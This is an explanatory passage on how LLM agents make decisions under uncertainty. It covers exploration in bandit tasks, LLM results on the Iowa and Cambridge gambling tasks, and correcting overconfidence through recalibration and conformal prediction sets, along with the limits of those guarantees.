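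An agent that settles on one arm early does badly in the changing task. The arms start with average rewards of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and each average drifts randomly while moving back towards 50. After 100 rounds, the pull towards 50 alone has reduced the gap between the first and last arms from 60 to about 11, so random drift can easily change which arm is best. An agent that doesn't revisit the other arms can't tell when one of them has become the best.

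### Why another study found near-optimal choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, 120 on each of three psychological tests.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run because their penalties are larger. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to standard bandit algorithms.

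This is consistent with the bandit results. The Iowa task has only four options, which don't change, so an agent can soon try them all. Two of the decks are equally good, and the score counts only how often a player picks either of them. An agent that finds one good deck and never looks further can get a perfect score from then on, but the same habit leads to poor results when there are 20 arms or the rewards change. Li and colleagues also tested more capable models than the Gemma and Qwen models in the bandit studies.

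The Cambridge Gambling Task needs no exploration. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The models almost always bet on the more common colour, and did so more often than people. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of their points whether the split was 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people staked around 25% at 6 to 4 and much more at 9 to 1. Gemini staked so little that it scored worse than people did.

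The best of these strategies depends on the agent's utility function. If a win pays the amount staked, the expected gain at 6 to 4 is 0.2 times the stake, so an agent that wants the highest average score should stake as much as it can. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth should stake 20% of that wealth at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which is closer to what people did. "Near-optimal" here means close to the best average score, but a company might not want an agent that stakes 90% of its budget on a 60% chance.

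### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is to recalibrate the probabilities using past results. Suppose the agent assigned a 0.95 probability of success to each of 400 past tasks and succeeded at 320 of them. The developer replaces 0.95 with 0.8, and the agent then defers instead of losing 10 on average.

Simeone shows theoretically that if the probabilities are calibrated, picking the action with the highest expected utility does at least as well on average as any other policy that relies only on them. The agent's estimate of how well it will do is then also correct on average.

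Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 65% of unusual ones, and both kinds are equally common. If it always states a 0.8 chance of success, it is calibrated, but it always defers and gains nothing. If it can tell the two kinds apart, it attempts the routine tasks and gains an average of 5 on each. Recalibration can't give an agent this ability, but most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested had at least some of it.

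The method also needs a lot of data when the threshold is high. Estimating a true success rate near 0.9 to within 0.02 takes about 900 past tasks. If the agent attempts only tasks it expects to solve, the records will contain no results for the rest.

### Prediction sets and their guarantees

The agent can use a set of states that very probably contains the true one, instead of a probability, and apply maximin to that set, with the guarantee described earlier. Simeone adds that, if the set is chosen well, this method is as good as any other for an agent that wants the highest utility it can secure with a given probability.

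Conformal prediction constructs such sets from past cases:

1. For each past case, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true state.
2. With n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new case, include every state whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

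For example, with 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If this is 0.85, the set includes every state with a stated probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the language model gives 0.7 to "model right", 0.2 to "minor difference" and 0.1 to "hidden dependency". The set then leaves out "hidden dependency", and Test has the highest worst-case utility over the other two states, at 70. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the set contains all three states and the agent defers.

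The set for a new case contains the true state with at least 90% probability, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the model's probabilities are useless, the sets become so large that the agent nearly always defers.

However, conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over all cases, as Simeone points out. In the earlier example, success gains 10 and failure loses 90. Suppose the set contains both success and failure for half the tasks, so the agent defers. For the other half, the set contains only success, so the agent acts, but it succeeds just 80% of the time. The set includes the true outcome in 100% of the first half and 80% of the second, or 90% overall, which meets the 90% guarantee. Yet the agent loses an average of 10 each time it acts. The developer should therefore check the error rate separately for the cases in which the agent acts.

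Both repairs also assume that new cases resemble past ones. Suppose 5% of changes have a hidden dependency, and the agent's sets always leave that state out. The sets then contain the true state 95% of the time. If a reorganisation raises the share of hidden dependencies to 30%, the sets contain the true state only 70% of the time, and the agent can't tell from the sets that anything has changed. Recalibration fails in the same way because it still uses the old success rate.

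Developers can watch for this by recording how often the sets are wrong. Under a 90% guarantee, no more than about 10 in 100 should be wrong, so 30 would be a clear warning, but it comes only after the agent has made the mistakes. A new version of the model can also change the error scores, so developers should retest the cutoff before letting the new version act.
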